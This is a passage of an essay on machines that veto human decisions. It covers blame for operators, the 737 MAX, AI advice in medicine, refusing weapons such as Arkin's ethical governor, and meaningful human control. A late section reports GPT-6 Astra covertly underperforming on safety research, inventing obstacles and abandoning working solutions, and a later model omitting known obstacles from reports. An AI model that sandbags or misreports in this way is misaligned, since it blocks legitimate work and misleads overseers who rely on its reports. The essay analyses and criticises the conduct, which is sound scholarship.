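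*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) may explain part of the disagreement. Its three studies, with 628 people, described humans and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and war. Blame depended on which of them had broken a norm, not on which was the machine. Blaming one party more also made people blame the other less. Machines may therefore get less blame mainly when people see them as assistants to a human. If so, a hospital that presents its software as a "decision aid" may be shifting blame to its doctors, even if the software can block their orders.

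People may also share credit with a machine more readily than blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held a human driver less responsible for a crash, and an AI assistant more responsible, when the assistant was active than when it was switched off. The assistant's responsibility rating rose almost three times as much when the drive ended safely as when it ended in a crash. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) notes in a short review that people tend to hold humans less responsible as automation increases, but still hold them partly responsible even at high levels.

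### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator takes the damage instead, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

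One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

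Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, whose crew stalled the aircraft after the speed sensors iced up. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors. The certification rules encouraged this emphasis because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over, so any failure after that is officially the pilot's.

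Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. The technicians had triggered a software fault by typing commands quickly, and the display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had been working for months before the accidents became widely known. She expects crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when an operator was visibly in charge and the causes are still unclear.

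Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often it applies. The experiments on shared driving partly support it. People blamed a machine less when a human had also made a mistake, but they blamed the machine when the human had clearly done nothing wrong. An operator is therefore more likely to become a crumple zone when the system fails to veto a mistake than when it vetoes a correct decision, provided the public learns that the decision was correct.

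Engineers who study how people work with machines complained about the problem long before Elish named it. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. That wording has not changed for decades, while computers have taken over much of the control. *An Ethical Inquiry of the Effect of Cockpit Automation* (Holford, 2022) describes a "dissonance" between airline pilots' ultimate responsibility and the effects of automation on their role.

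Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, sets out what the pilot's responsibility requires:

1. The pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.
2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
3. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved in the operation.
4. To be involved, the pilot must be informed.
5. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which must therefore behave predictably.

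Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, since people make mistakes too. But a hard veto conflicts with his requirement that the pilot be in command, because the pilot is not in command of a manoeuvre that the computer forbids. Billings would resolve the conflict by giving the pilot more authority. Another solution is to give up the premise that the pilot is responsible, which he treats as axiomatic, and make whoever set the limit responsible for what it prevents. Either would be fair to the pilot, but it is unfair to keep the limit and still hold the pilot responsible for everything.

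In a seminar presentation, the engineer David Woods (2025) extended the complaint to AI. He warned that AI agents will misbehave as people give them more authority, and that more capable agents will do more damage when they misbehave. He calls such automation "strong and wrong" because it has the power to act on a mistaken picture of the world.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a good test of both ideas. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa in March 2019. In both, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was fixed-rule software that moved part of the tail itself, but it also effectively overrode the pilots' decision to raise the nose.

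Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS used one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose, for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling the column back, which stopped other automatic tail movements on the 737, did not stop MCAS. On both flights that crashed, the sensor was wrong. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

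Pilots could disable MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail, so it was closer to a soft veto than a hard one. But before the first crash, pilots' manuals and training did not describe it. According to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing also failed to tell key staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about changes to the software before the FAA decided what training pilots would need.

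After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines to use the existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself. In the later Ethiopian Airlines crash, the pilots cut power to the motor that moves the tail, but they were flying too fast to move it by hand. They turned the power back on, and the automated system, MCAS, pushed the nose down again. Being able to override a machine is of little use if the operator has to undo the override to regain control.

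Some of the early blame fell on the pilots, as Elish's theory predicts. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the crews had not completely followed the procedures. The next month Sam Graves, a senior Republican on the House transportation committee, told a hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

Official investigations gave a broader explanation. Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that nine factors contributed to the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on one sensor, the lack of information about MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and poor oversight by the FAA. Ethiopia's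 final report in 2022 attributed the second crash to MCAS. US investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the report did not adequately cover the crew's performance.

The pilots therefore served as a crumple zone only until long investigations shifted much of the blame to the manufacturer, as had happened with the Therac-25. Billings's argument fits the case better, because the Lion Air crew had formal authority over the aircraft but were neither informed of the program that was working against them nor able to monitor it.

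The investigations did not lead to a criminal conviction. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA, but agreed to defer the case in return for payments of $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. They charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2024 the government concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

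The U.S. Department of Justice says that it reached a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May 2025 and that O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November. The agreement requires Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. It also lets the company choose its own compliance consultant, whereas an earlier arrangement might have imposed an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor said that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal, but that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

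Some of the victims' families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government had not violated their rights under the law on crime victims. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), so the dismissal stands.

In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families in the civil lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash. Boeing has therefore faced consequences, but no criminal trial has tested its account of its decisions, and compensation alone does not explain those decisions to the families.

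### A doctor who follows or rejects advice

A doctor who uses an AI adviser can be sued for following its advice or for rejecting it. Most legal experts treat such software as a tool and hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026). The details vary between countries, but a patient claiming negligence must generally show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm.

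A doctor who follows wrong advice from software does not have a complete defence. The doctor may be liable for missing an error that a competent doctor would have caught, just as with a misread test. If the error came from a hidden flaw in the training data, the doctor has a better defence, and the patient may have a claim against the manufacturer. The hospital may also have to pay because it employs the doctor.

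A doctor who rejects a software system's advice is not negligent just because the advice proves right, since a competent doctor may have had good reason to disagree. But Iong notes that courts could begin to treat the use of very accurate software as part of normal care, and a doctor who ignored it would then find it harder to defend the decision. Iong warns that this possibility may push doctors into "routine deferment", in which they follow the software against their own judgement.

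Liability can turn advice into a de facto veto, as an example with invented numbers shows. A doctor wants to send a patient home, but the software advises admission. The doctor is right, because going home carries a 1% risk of serious harm, while a hospital stay, with its infections and falls, carries a 2% risk. Suppose that every serious harm leads to a lawsuit, and the doctor would lose 30% of lawsuits after rejecting the advice but only 5% after following it.

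| Decision | Risk of harm to the patient | Chance that the doctor loses a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Send the patient home, against the advice | 1% | 0.3% |
| Admit the patient, as advised | 2% | 0.1% |

Following the advice to admit the patient doubles the patient's risk but cuts the doctor's legal risk by two-thirds. Following advice is legally safer for the doctor if it reduces the chance of losing a lawsuit by a larger factor than it increases the chance of harm. Here those factors are six and two. A doctor who cares enough about the patient will still reject the advice, but will face more legal risk for making the better decision.

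Iong relies on what legal commentators expect, not on a series of court judgments, so the warning doesn't show how often doctors lose such cases. But a de facto veto does not depend on how courts rule. Some doctors in the interview studies feared liability for disagreeing with AI, and that fear could be enough to make them comply. Awad and colleagues mention a similar suspicion about American judges, who may rely too heavily on risk scores in bail decisions because some of the blame will fall on the score if a released defendant commits a crime.

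The law could weaken this incentive. Courts could give weight to a reason the doctor recorded at the time, which would make a considered disagreement easier to defend. Legislators could also make hospitals or manufacturers pay for more of the harm. Iong favours keeping doctors primarily liable when AI only assists them, and shifting more liability to organisations as the AI becomes more autonomous. Making the hospital pay would protect the doctor from a ruinous judgment, but a hospital worried about its own costs might then order doctors to follow the software.

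A doctor cannot override software that has a hard veto. If the software blocks a necessary drug, the patient would struggle to show that the doctor caused the harm, unless the doctor failed to look for another treatment or report the problem. The patient would have a stronger claim against the hospital. Some legal theorists whom Iong cites argue that a hospital cannot delegate its duty of care to a machine. On that view, a hospital that let software make the final decision would still be responsible for the result.

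### What accountability for a veto requires

Someone can be held accountable for a veto only if people can find out who set the rule. A company name on the screen is not enough if a hospital chose the threshold. In England, the health software safety standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that deploys such software to appoint a senior clinician as its clinical safety officer. The officer oversees the assessment of the software's risks, so a doctor who wants to complain about a block knows whom to approach. This works only if the officer can get the rule changed or is in contact with someone who can.

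Investigators also need a record of each block and each override. Aircraft carry flight data recorders for this purpose. Investigators used the recorders from Air France Flight 447, found on the seabed in 2011, almost two years after the crash, to reconstruct what the crew and the computers had done. The Lion Air case shows why an incomplete record is dangerous. On the aircraft's previous flight, MCAS had also pushed the nose down, and that crew cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. They did not record the procedure in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

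A log of doctors' disagreements with the software can strengthen a de facto veto, so the log should also record each doctor's reason and, where possible, whether the software was right.

When a system blocks an action, the operator needs a reason specific enough to check, like the one in the Philadelphia message about the two drugs. The Lion Air pilots got no message that MCAS was active. A trained model may be able to report only that an order resembles past overdoses, which tells the doctor what kind of mistake to look for but not whether the model accounted for the patient's rare infection.

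Operators and affected people both need a way to appeal quickly enough to affect the outcome. In Philadelphia, doctors could at least telephone the pharmacy, but patients had no comparable way to challenge the block.

Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service in England began introducing in 2024, comes closer to what those patients needed. It lets patients and their families ask a different medical team for an urgent review if they worry that the patient is getting worse. The government introduced it after the death of Martha Mills, a 13-year-old whose parents' concerns had gone unheeded. A patient who was getting worse because software had blocked a drug could use it, though it was not designed for software.

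EU data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk estimate, though probably not to a doctor who weighed the estimate against the rest of the patient's chart.

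## Machines that refuse an order on moral or legal grounds

Most of the vetoes discussed so far catch mistakes that would lead to something the person doesn't want, such as a stalled aircraft or a bleeding patient. A machine could also block a deliberate act on the grounds that it is illegal or wrong. Roboticists have worked on this idea for weapons since the 2000s, because the laws of war already list many people and places that nobody may attack. Developers of language models now train them to refuse some requests on similar grounds.

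### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and checks every proposed use of force. It applies fixed rules and is not AI in today's sense.

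Each rule is a short record of whether it forbids or requires force, where it comes from and whether it is active on this mission. The record also contains an explanation for the operator and a logical condition that the computer can test. For example, the rule protecting cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The robot keeps the laws of war in a permanent store, which nobody can change without permission from two people. Rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when and where to use force, go in a temporary store and change from mission to mission.

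When the robot's control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital.
2. It tests the statements against every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
3. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none.
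4. It compares the available weapons and release positions to find the one that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even the best option would do too much damage for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
5. After a block, it reports which rule stopped the attack, so that the robot or its commander can plan something else.

The fourth step goes beyond a veto, because the governor chooses the weapon and where to release it.

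Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario recreated a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone found enemy soldiers in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

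These demonstrations show that the logic works as its designers intended. They are poor evidence of how it would perform in a war, because the team made up the weapon statistics and assumed the robot could tell fighters from civilians, which may be the hardest part of the job.

### Insisting on an attack the robot has refused

In the simulations, the governor blocked the robot's own proposals. If the operator wants the robot to fire anyway, the governor is vetoing a person's decision. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that an armed robot should refuse an unlawful order, as soldiers must. They also describe a "responsibility advisor", which handles disagreements between the operator and the governor.

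The operator starts using the advisor before the mission. They log in, pick a mission that a commander has approved, and read each rule that will require the robot to use force, along with real cases that illustrate it. They then read any prohibitions that have changed since their training and type their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, the operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction.

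| Governor's decision | Operator's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | None | The robot cannot fire |
| Block | Override | The robot can fire |
| Permit | None | The robot can fire |
| Permit | Override | The robot cannot fire |

One operator can halt an attack instantly. Overriding the system's refusal to attack takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who each enter a code. The operator must first read an explanation of every rule the attack would break and tick each one off. The system then notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities. The refusal is therefore a soft veto, but one that is very hard to override. It makes sense for halting an attack to be easier, since an army can usually resume an attack it halted by mistake but cannot undo a killing.

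The table's logic has a flaw, however, because an override reverses the governor's output, whatever it is. Suppose the operator halts a permitted attack, and the target then drives up to a hospital. The governor's output changes to a block, and the override, if still on, turns that block into permission to fire. A safe version would need a separate stop signal that always takes priority. Arkin and colleagues probably intended one, since they describe the halt elsewhere as an emergency stop.

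The advisor is partly an answer to Sparrow's argument that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. If two people read the warnings and fire anyway, both have the control and knowledge that moral responsibility requires. Typing a name before the mission does less to establish responsibility. Like the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose, it makes the operator answerable for other people's rules and for sensor errors that nobody has seen yet, but it doesn't make the operator blameworthy for them. Arkin and colleagues partly recognise this, because they also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

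They are unsure whether anyone should be able to override a refusal. In favour of an override, they cite the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks that leaders facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and live with the guilt. Against it, they point out that it gives soldiers a way to commit war crimes, and write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". Without an override, the refusal would be a hard veto, and a mistake by the governor could only prevent an attack.

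The kind of catastrophe Walzer describes is a weak reason to put an override on a drone, since a state in such danger would have other weapons. The risk of a mistaken refusal is a better reason. If the governor misidentifies a farm building as a shrine while soldiers nearby are under fire, the soldiers need someone who can correct the error quickly, and two people working through a list of rules may take too long.

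### A weapon that recognises only a few things

Arkin's robot finds its own targets, so it needs rules for everything it might do. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a weapon with a much smaller job, which they call minimally-just AI, or MinAI. A person chooses the target and orders the strike, and the weapon checks the target area for a protected symbol such as the red cross, a protected site such as a hospital, or a signal of surrender. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, it abandons the attack. *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the argument by Scholz and Galliott, adds people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), for example because they are wounded, to this list.

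MinAI is designed to veto a person's decision by suppressing an attack that a human has ordered. It is a hard veto because neither version of the paper describes a way for the operator to override it.

The first argument for the narrow design concerns the mistakes a machine might make. To decide whether an attack is proportionate, a machine has to weigh a military gain against civilian deaths, which Galliott and Scholz doubt it can do reliably, whereas it only has to recognise a shape to identify a red cross. The worst mistakes also differ, because a robot that reasons badly about what it may attack could kill people whom no human had chosen as a target, while MinAI can only call off an attack or fail to call one off.

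Galliott and Scholz add that the technology already exists and that people would still choose targets through normal military procedures, which keeps the machine's decisions closer to human ones. They conclude that armed forces have a moral duty to develop MinAI. They think a machine with a full set of ethical rules might do good in some circumstances, but that nobody is obliged to build one and that building one could even be wrong.

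One of their examples suggests that the list of protected things would not stay short. In it, a guided bomb hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. A train carries no protective symbol, so the weapon would have to recognise trains, and probably buses, markets and weddings as well. Each addition would save lives but require more of the interpretation that the design is meant to avoid.

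A weapon that can call off attacks will sometimes call off lawful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one strike in 1,000 is about to hit something protected that the planners missed. The weapon detects 90% of these cases, but it also detects a protected sign in 1% of ordinary strikes. It would then call off about 11 lawful strikes for each disaster it prevented. That may be well worth it if the crew can check the pictures and strike again an hour later, but it is much harder to accept if soldiers under fire are waiting for the strike.

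### Mistakes, tricks and obedience

Galliott and Scholz take seriously the possibility that the weapon will misidentify objects. In an experiment they discuss, marks that looked like ordinary wear made image-recognition software classify stop signs as speed-limit signs every time. A second team found that the same marks never fooled software that first had to locate the sign in the scene. Galliott and Scholz want developers to share their code and training images so that researchers everywhere can look for weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the system.

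If the weapon fails to detect a real red cross, the people inside the building are no worse off than they would be with an ordinary bomb, unless soldiers have come to rely on the check. The weapon may also detect a red cross that is not there and stop a lawful strike, an error that an enemy can cause on purpose.

The laws of war forbid fighters to shelter behind a false red cross, but some will do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz reply that an army can ask the Red Cross whether a suspicious site is genuine, and that surveillance will detect new symbols because they are designed to be conspicuous. They add that the weapon responds only to unexpected signs, so planners who know that a red cross is false can allow for it in advance. But then anyone who can declare a symbol false can switch off the veto. The two-person rule in Arkin's design would help here.

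Enemies may also try to blind the weapon's sensors. Galliott and Scholz answer that a real hospital would not defend itself this way, so a target that does so doesn't need the protection. But patients in a real hospital would still need protection if a fighter jammed the sensors from the street outside.

Another danger is that the soldiers using the weapon may start to treat "not blocked" as "permitted". MinAI checks for only a handful of signs, so a strike it doesn't block could still hit a family in an unmarked house, just as other pairs of drugs could still be dangerous when the Philadelphia software gave no warning. Suppose that one wrongful strike in five involves something the weapon can recognise, and that it stops 90% of those. It then prevents 18% of all wrongful strikes. If soldiers who trust the weapon take less care and order 22% more wrongful strikes of every kind, about as many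 will be carried out as without the weapon's checks.

Galliott and Scholz raise a version of this worry about more ambitious systems, warning that operators who leave hard decisions to a machine may lose their own moral skill. Their own design is less exposed to it because the weapon checks only for red crosses and white flags and does not judge the attack itself. Arkin's governor does judge the attack, and issues a "permission to fire". Soldiers would find it easier to remember the difference between checking for symbols and judging an attack if the weapon displayed a list of what it had looked for instead of a green light. No experiment has yet measured how much soldiers relax with either design.

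Existing military law requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders. Arkin and colleagues cite this in answer to an objection commanders may raise, that an army cannot function if its weapons disobey. A weapon that refuses to bomb a hospital is doing what its operator should have done. The law they cite also supports a narrow veto. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless the soldier knew it was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. Soldiers therefore have to disobey mainly when the crime is obvious, such as an attack on a marked hospital or surrendering troops. A machine that questioned every judgement of proportionality would be exercising more independence than the law expects of a private.

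A weapon that can refuse orders is in some ways easier to command than a soldier who can, because the commander can learn its rules beforehand and every copy follows them. But a soldier who refuses can change their mind after hearing an explanation, while a missile that has wrongly detected a red cross will fly past its target, and an explanation cannot change its course.

Armed forces have so far shown little enthusiasm. Arkin told the magazine Communications of the ACM that his project had been "a hard sell". The US Army gave him $300,000 over three years, less than any of his earlier defence grants, and he did not know whether the Army would ever use the system. He said he received "little or no feedback" after handing in the work. But he thought the military had reasons to care, since war crimes lead to prosecutions, damage soldiers' morale and turn local people against an army.

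One researcher's experience cannot show what armed forces in general want, but their reluctance would be easy to understand. A weapon that can refuse orders has one more way to fail in battle, and an enemy can learn to trigger the refusal. Arkin's version would also report its own side's soldiers to international authorities, so even an army that meant to obey the law might hesitate to buy it.

### The freedom to spare someone

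Refusing weapons would protect people whom the law says soldiers may not kill. Soldiers sometimes go further and spare someone they are allowed to kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote about an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell held his fire, partly because of the trousers. Walzer collected several such stories, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use them to argue against fully autonomous weapons:

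1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but do not require them to.
2. A soldier can therefore always hold fire, whether from pity, on principle or on a whim.
3. An autonomous weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds turns the permission into an instruction.
4. Nobody involved can then choose otherwise, and the person in its sights has no hope of mercy.

Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this loss of choice injures human dignity, even if the weapon obeys the law better than soldiers do. In a shorter version of the argument, they compare the law to a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. Human restraint keeps harm well below that ceiling, and autonomous weapons could raise harm to it.

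They accept that their objection to autonomous weapons might be outweighed if the weapons greatly reduced suffering. A weapon that sometimes held its fire, as people do, would also weaken the objection, although they see few signs that any state plans to build one.

Critics point out that soldiers also depart from the law out of anger, fear and revenge. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this difficulty by valuing the choice itself rather than the compassion behind it, but a soldier who can choose freely can choose to murder a prisoner. A veto that can only restrain handles this problem much better. If Orwell's rifle had contained MinAI, he could still have lowered it, and it would have stopped him only if he had tried to shoot a man it recognised as surrendering. Soldiers would keep their freedom to show mercy but lose some of their freedom to commit atrocities, a freedom that Persson and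 Savulescu thought hardly worth having.

Arkin's robot does not fit as well. Its third check blocks any attack that the rules of engagement do not require. This is meant to add restraint, but it also means that the robot must fire once an attack passes every check. Mercy then depends on the operator pressing the stop button. An operator might notice the trousers while watching one robot closely, but probably not while supervising ten.

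A veto that can only block a shot could still make it harder for soldiers to show mercy. If a rifle's display confirms that the man in its sights is not surrendering, and the soldier lets him go, the man may later kill one of the soldier's comrades. The log will then show that the weapon would have allowed the shot. A soldier who expects to explain this at an inquiry has the same kind of reason to shoot as the doctor who admits a healthy patient because the software advised it. Arkin's advisor would add to the pressure because, when an operator halts an attack, it displays the rules of engagement that the operator is neglecting.

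Shany and Shereshevsky would probably say that this soldier still has the choice that matters. They do not extend their objection to AI that recommends targets, even if soldiers nearly always defer to it, because soldiers can still formally say no. That standard is low, since a formal ability is of little use to someone who has half a second to decide or expects to be punished for deciding wrongly. An army that wanted to protect the freedom to spare could have its weapons record when they fire and when they refuse to, but not when a soldier holds fire.

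### Open refusal and silent underperformance

Language models also refuse on moral and legal grounds, usually with far less at stake in each case. If a model openly declines a task, the user knows it has refused and can explain why the request is legitimate, rephrase it, complain to the developer or use another tool. Arkin's governor gives the operator a similar chance to respond by showing which rule caused each block.

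A model can also hold back without telling anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models, sometimes did worse work on AI safety research than on other research of the same kind. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes one researcher whose project stalled for days until they switched models.

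This behaviour has the effect of a veto, because it blocks the researcher's decision to carry out the project. But the researcher cannot contest it, because they do not know it has happened. They may conclude that the method does not work and drop a good idea. A mistaken open refusal wastes some of the user's time, while a mistaken silent one can also leave them with a false belief, which they may pass on to colleagues. Nobody can count the wrongful vetoes either, because each one looks like an ordinary failure.

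It is uncertain why the model does this. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls silent sabotage of safety work perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. He also quotes a milder explanation from the researcher Marcus Williams, that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Some evidence supports Williams. The problem grew worse when the model was instructed to be careful, and IT之家 reports that the gap nearly vanished once OpenAI excluded cases where the model's written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. OpenAI found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives absent from that reasoning.

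The model's motive makes little difference to the person doing the research. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and a model might reasonably decline to help with that. But it is wrong for the model to pretend to help, just as it is wrong for a pharmacist who disagrees with a prescription to quietly hand over a weaker dose.

The difficulty persists in later models. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the two models it released that month were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Such an omission hides the information a person would need to spot a refusal, though it is not itself a refusal.

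Two months before OpenAI's report, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that forbids this kind of concealment and ranks human control above finishing a task. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model must fail a task if completing it would break a rule, and may not hide its reasoning from human reviewers. Models must also let people interrupt, correct or shut them down. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) notes that the draft also warns against unnecessary refusals and asks models to weigh how likely and how serious the harm would be.

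Like Arkin's design, the draft treats an order to stop differently from an order to go ahead. A person can always stop the model, but neither a user nor a business that deploys it can make it break an absolute rule, such as the ban on helping with chemical weapons. The draft has no equivalent of the two keys for those rules, so the refusal is meant to be a hard veto. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft, and a revised version is due to guide the company's work from 2027. Unlike the OpenAI report, which gives evidence of a real model acting against its developer's wishes, the draft is therefore evidence only of what Microsoft wants from its models.

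### Whose veto a trained refusal is

Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) reports that, under Microsoft's draft, the models are to have no goals of their own, only those of their users, the businesses that deploy them and the code itself. When a user's request conflicts with the code, the code comes first. The refusal is therefore Microsoft's veto, and the model enforces it, as the ordering software did for the hospital in Philadelphia. The "human control" that the refusal protects is the company's control, which leaves the human user with less.

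GPT-6 Astra's refusal does not fit the answer that such a veto is the developer's. The model held back work by OpenAI's own researchers that the company wanted done.

The behaviour developed during training, which OpenAI designed and ran, so the veto was not necessarily the model's own in the way a soldier's refusal is the soldier's. A company can train a model to veto people's decisions without intending to. IT之家 reports that, in some tests, one of the automated graders used in training tended to favour answers that held something back without saying so over open refusals and full answers, though OpenAI could not establish that this caused the behaviour.

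It is easy to confuse whose judgement a refusal expresses with who must answer for it. A refusal expresses the developer's judgement if it follows a rule the developer wrote, or if the developer would stand by it after looking at the case. Some refusals meet neither condition and express nobody's considered judgement, unless a model can have one of its own. The developer must answer for all of them, because it trained the model, chose to release it and is the only party that can retrain it. If another business has added its own restrictions, that business must answer for those.

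Arkin and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by keeping opaque machine learning out of the governor. Its rules are written in readable sentences, so anyone who objects to a block can find the rule behind it and the person who wrote it. A trained model may have no such rule, but if it openly refuses a request, the user can at least ask the developer to review the refusal. If the model silently underperforms instead, no user complains, so the developer has to look for the problem, as OpenAI did after its staff became suspicious.

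## Whether an operator under a veto still has meaningful control

If a machine's refusal follows a rule that someone wrote and would defend, that person has some control over the result even when the operator has none. Whether this is enough depends on what human control is meant to achieve. Diplomats and philosophers have argued about that for more than a decade, mostly in relation to autonomous weapons, where they fear that a machine will act and nobody will stop it.

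In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase caught on partly because it was vague. Governments that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was could still agree that people should control it. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token control, such as that of a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that having an operator in the process is not enough, because the operator may have too little information and time, and may tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

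### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define the term more exactly. They start from guidance control, the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza's learner driver Sally had over the car. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory from one person to a system of people and machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

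The first is **tracking**, which requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its mercury would have stood at a different height if the temperature had been different. Similarly, a weapon tracks a commander's reason to spare children only if it would hold back whenever children were at the target, and would not hold back for that reason when there were none. A good record is not enough to establish tracking. One image classifier reliably separated photos of wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

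The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person does not have to be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time they crash, but they are responsible because of their earlier choice to drink.

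The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition and there is a responsibility gap. Something similar happened before the Lion Air crash, when Boeing understood MCAS but relied on pilots to correct it, even though their manuals did not describe it.

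Neither condition requires the person in control to be the operator. A system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislature. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* shows how far this departs from ordinary engineering. It bases control mainly on whether a system's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons, and less on whether the controller is causing that behaviour. The conditions also do not guarantee that anyone uses the control well. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it.

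### A hard veto: the Airbus stall limit

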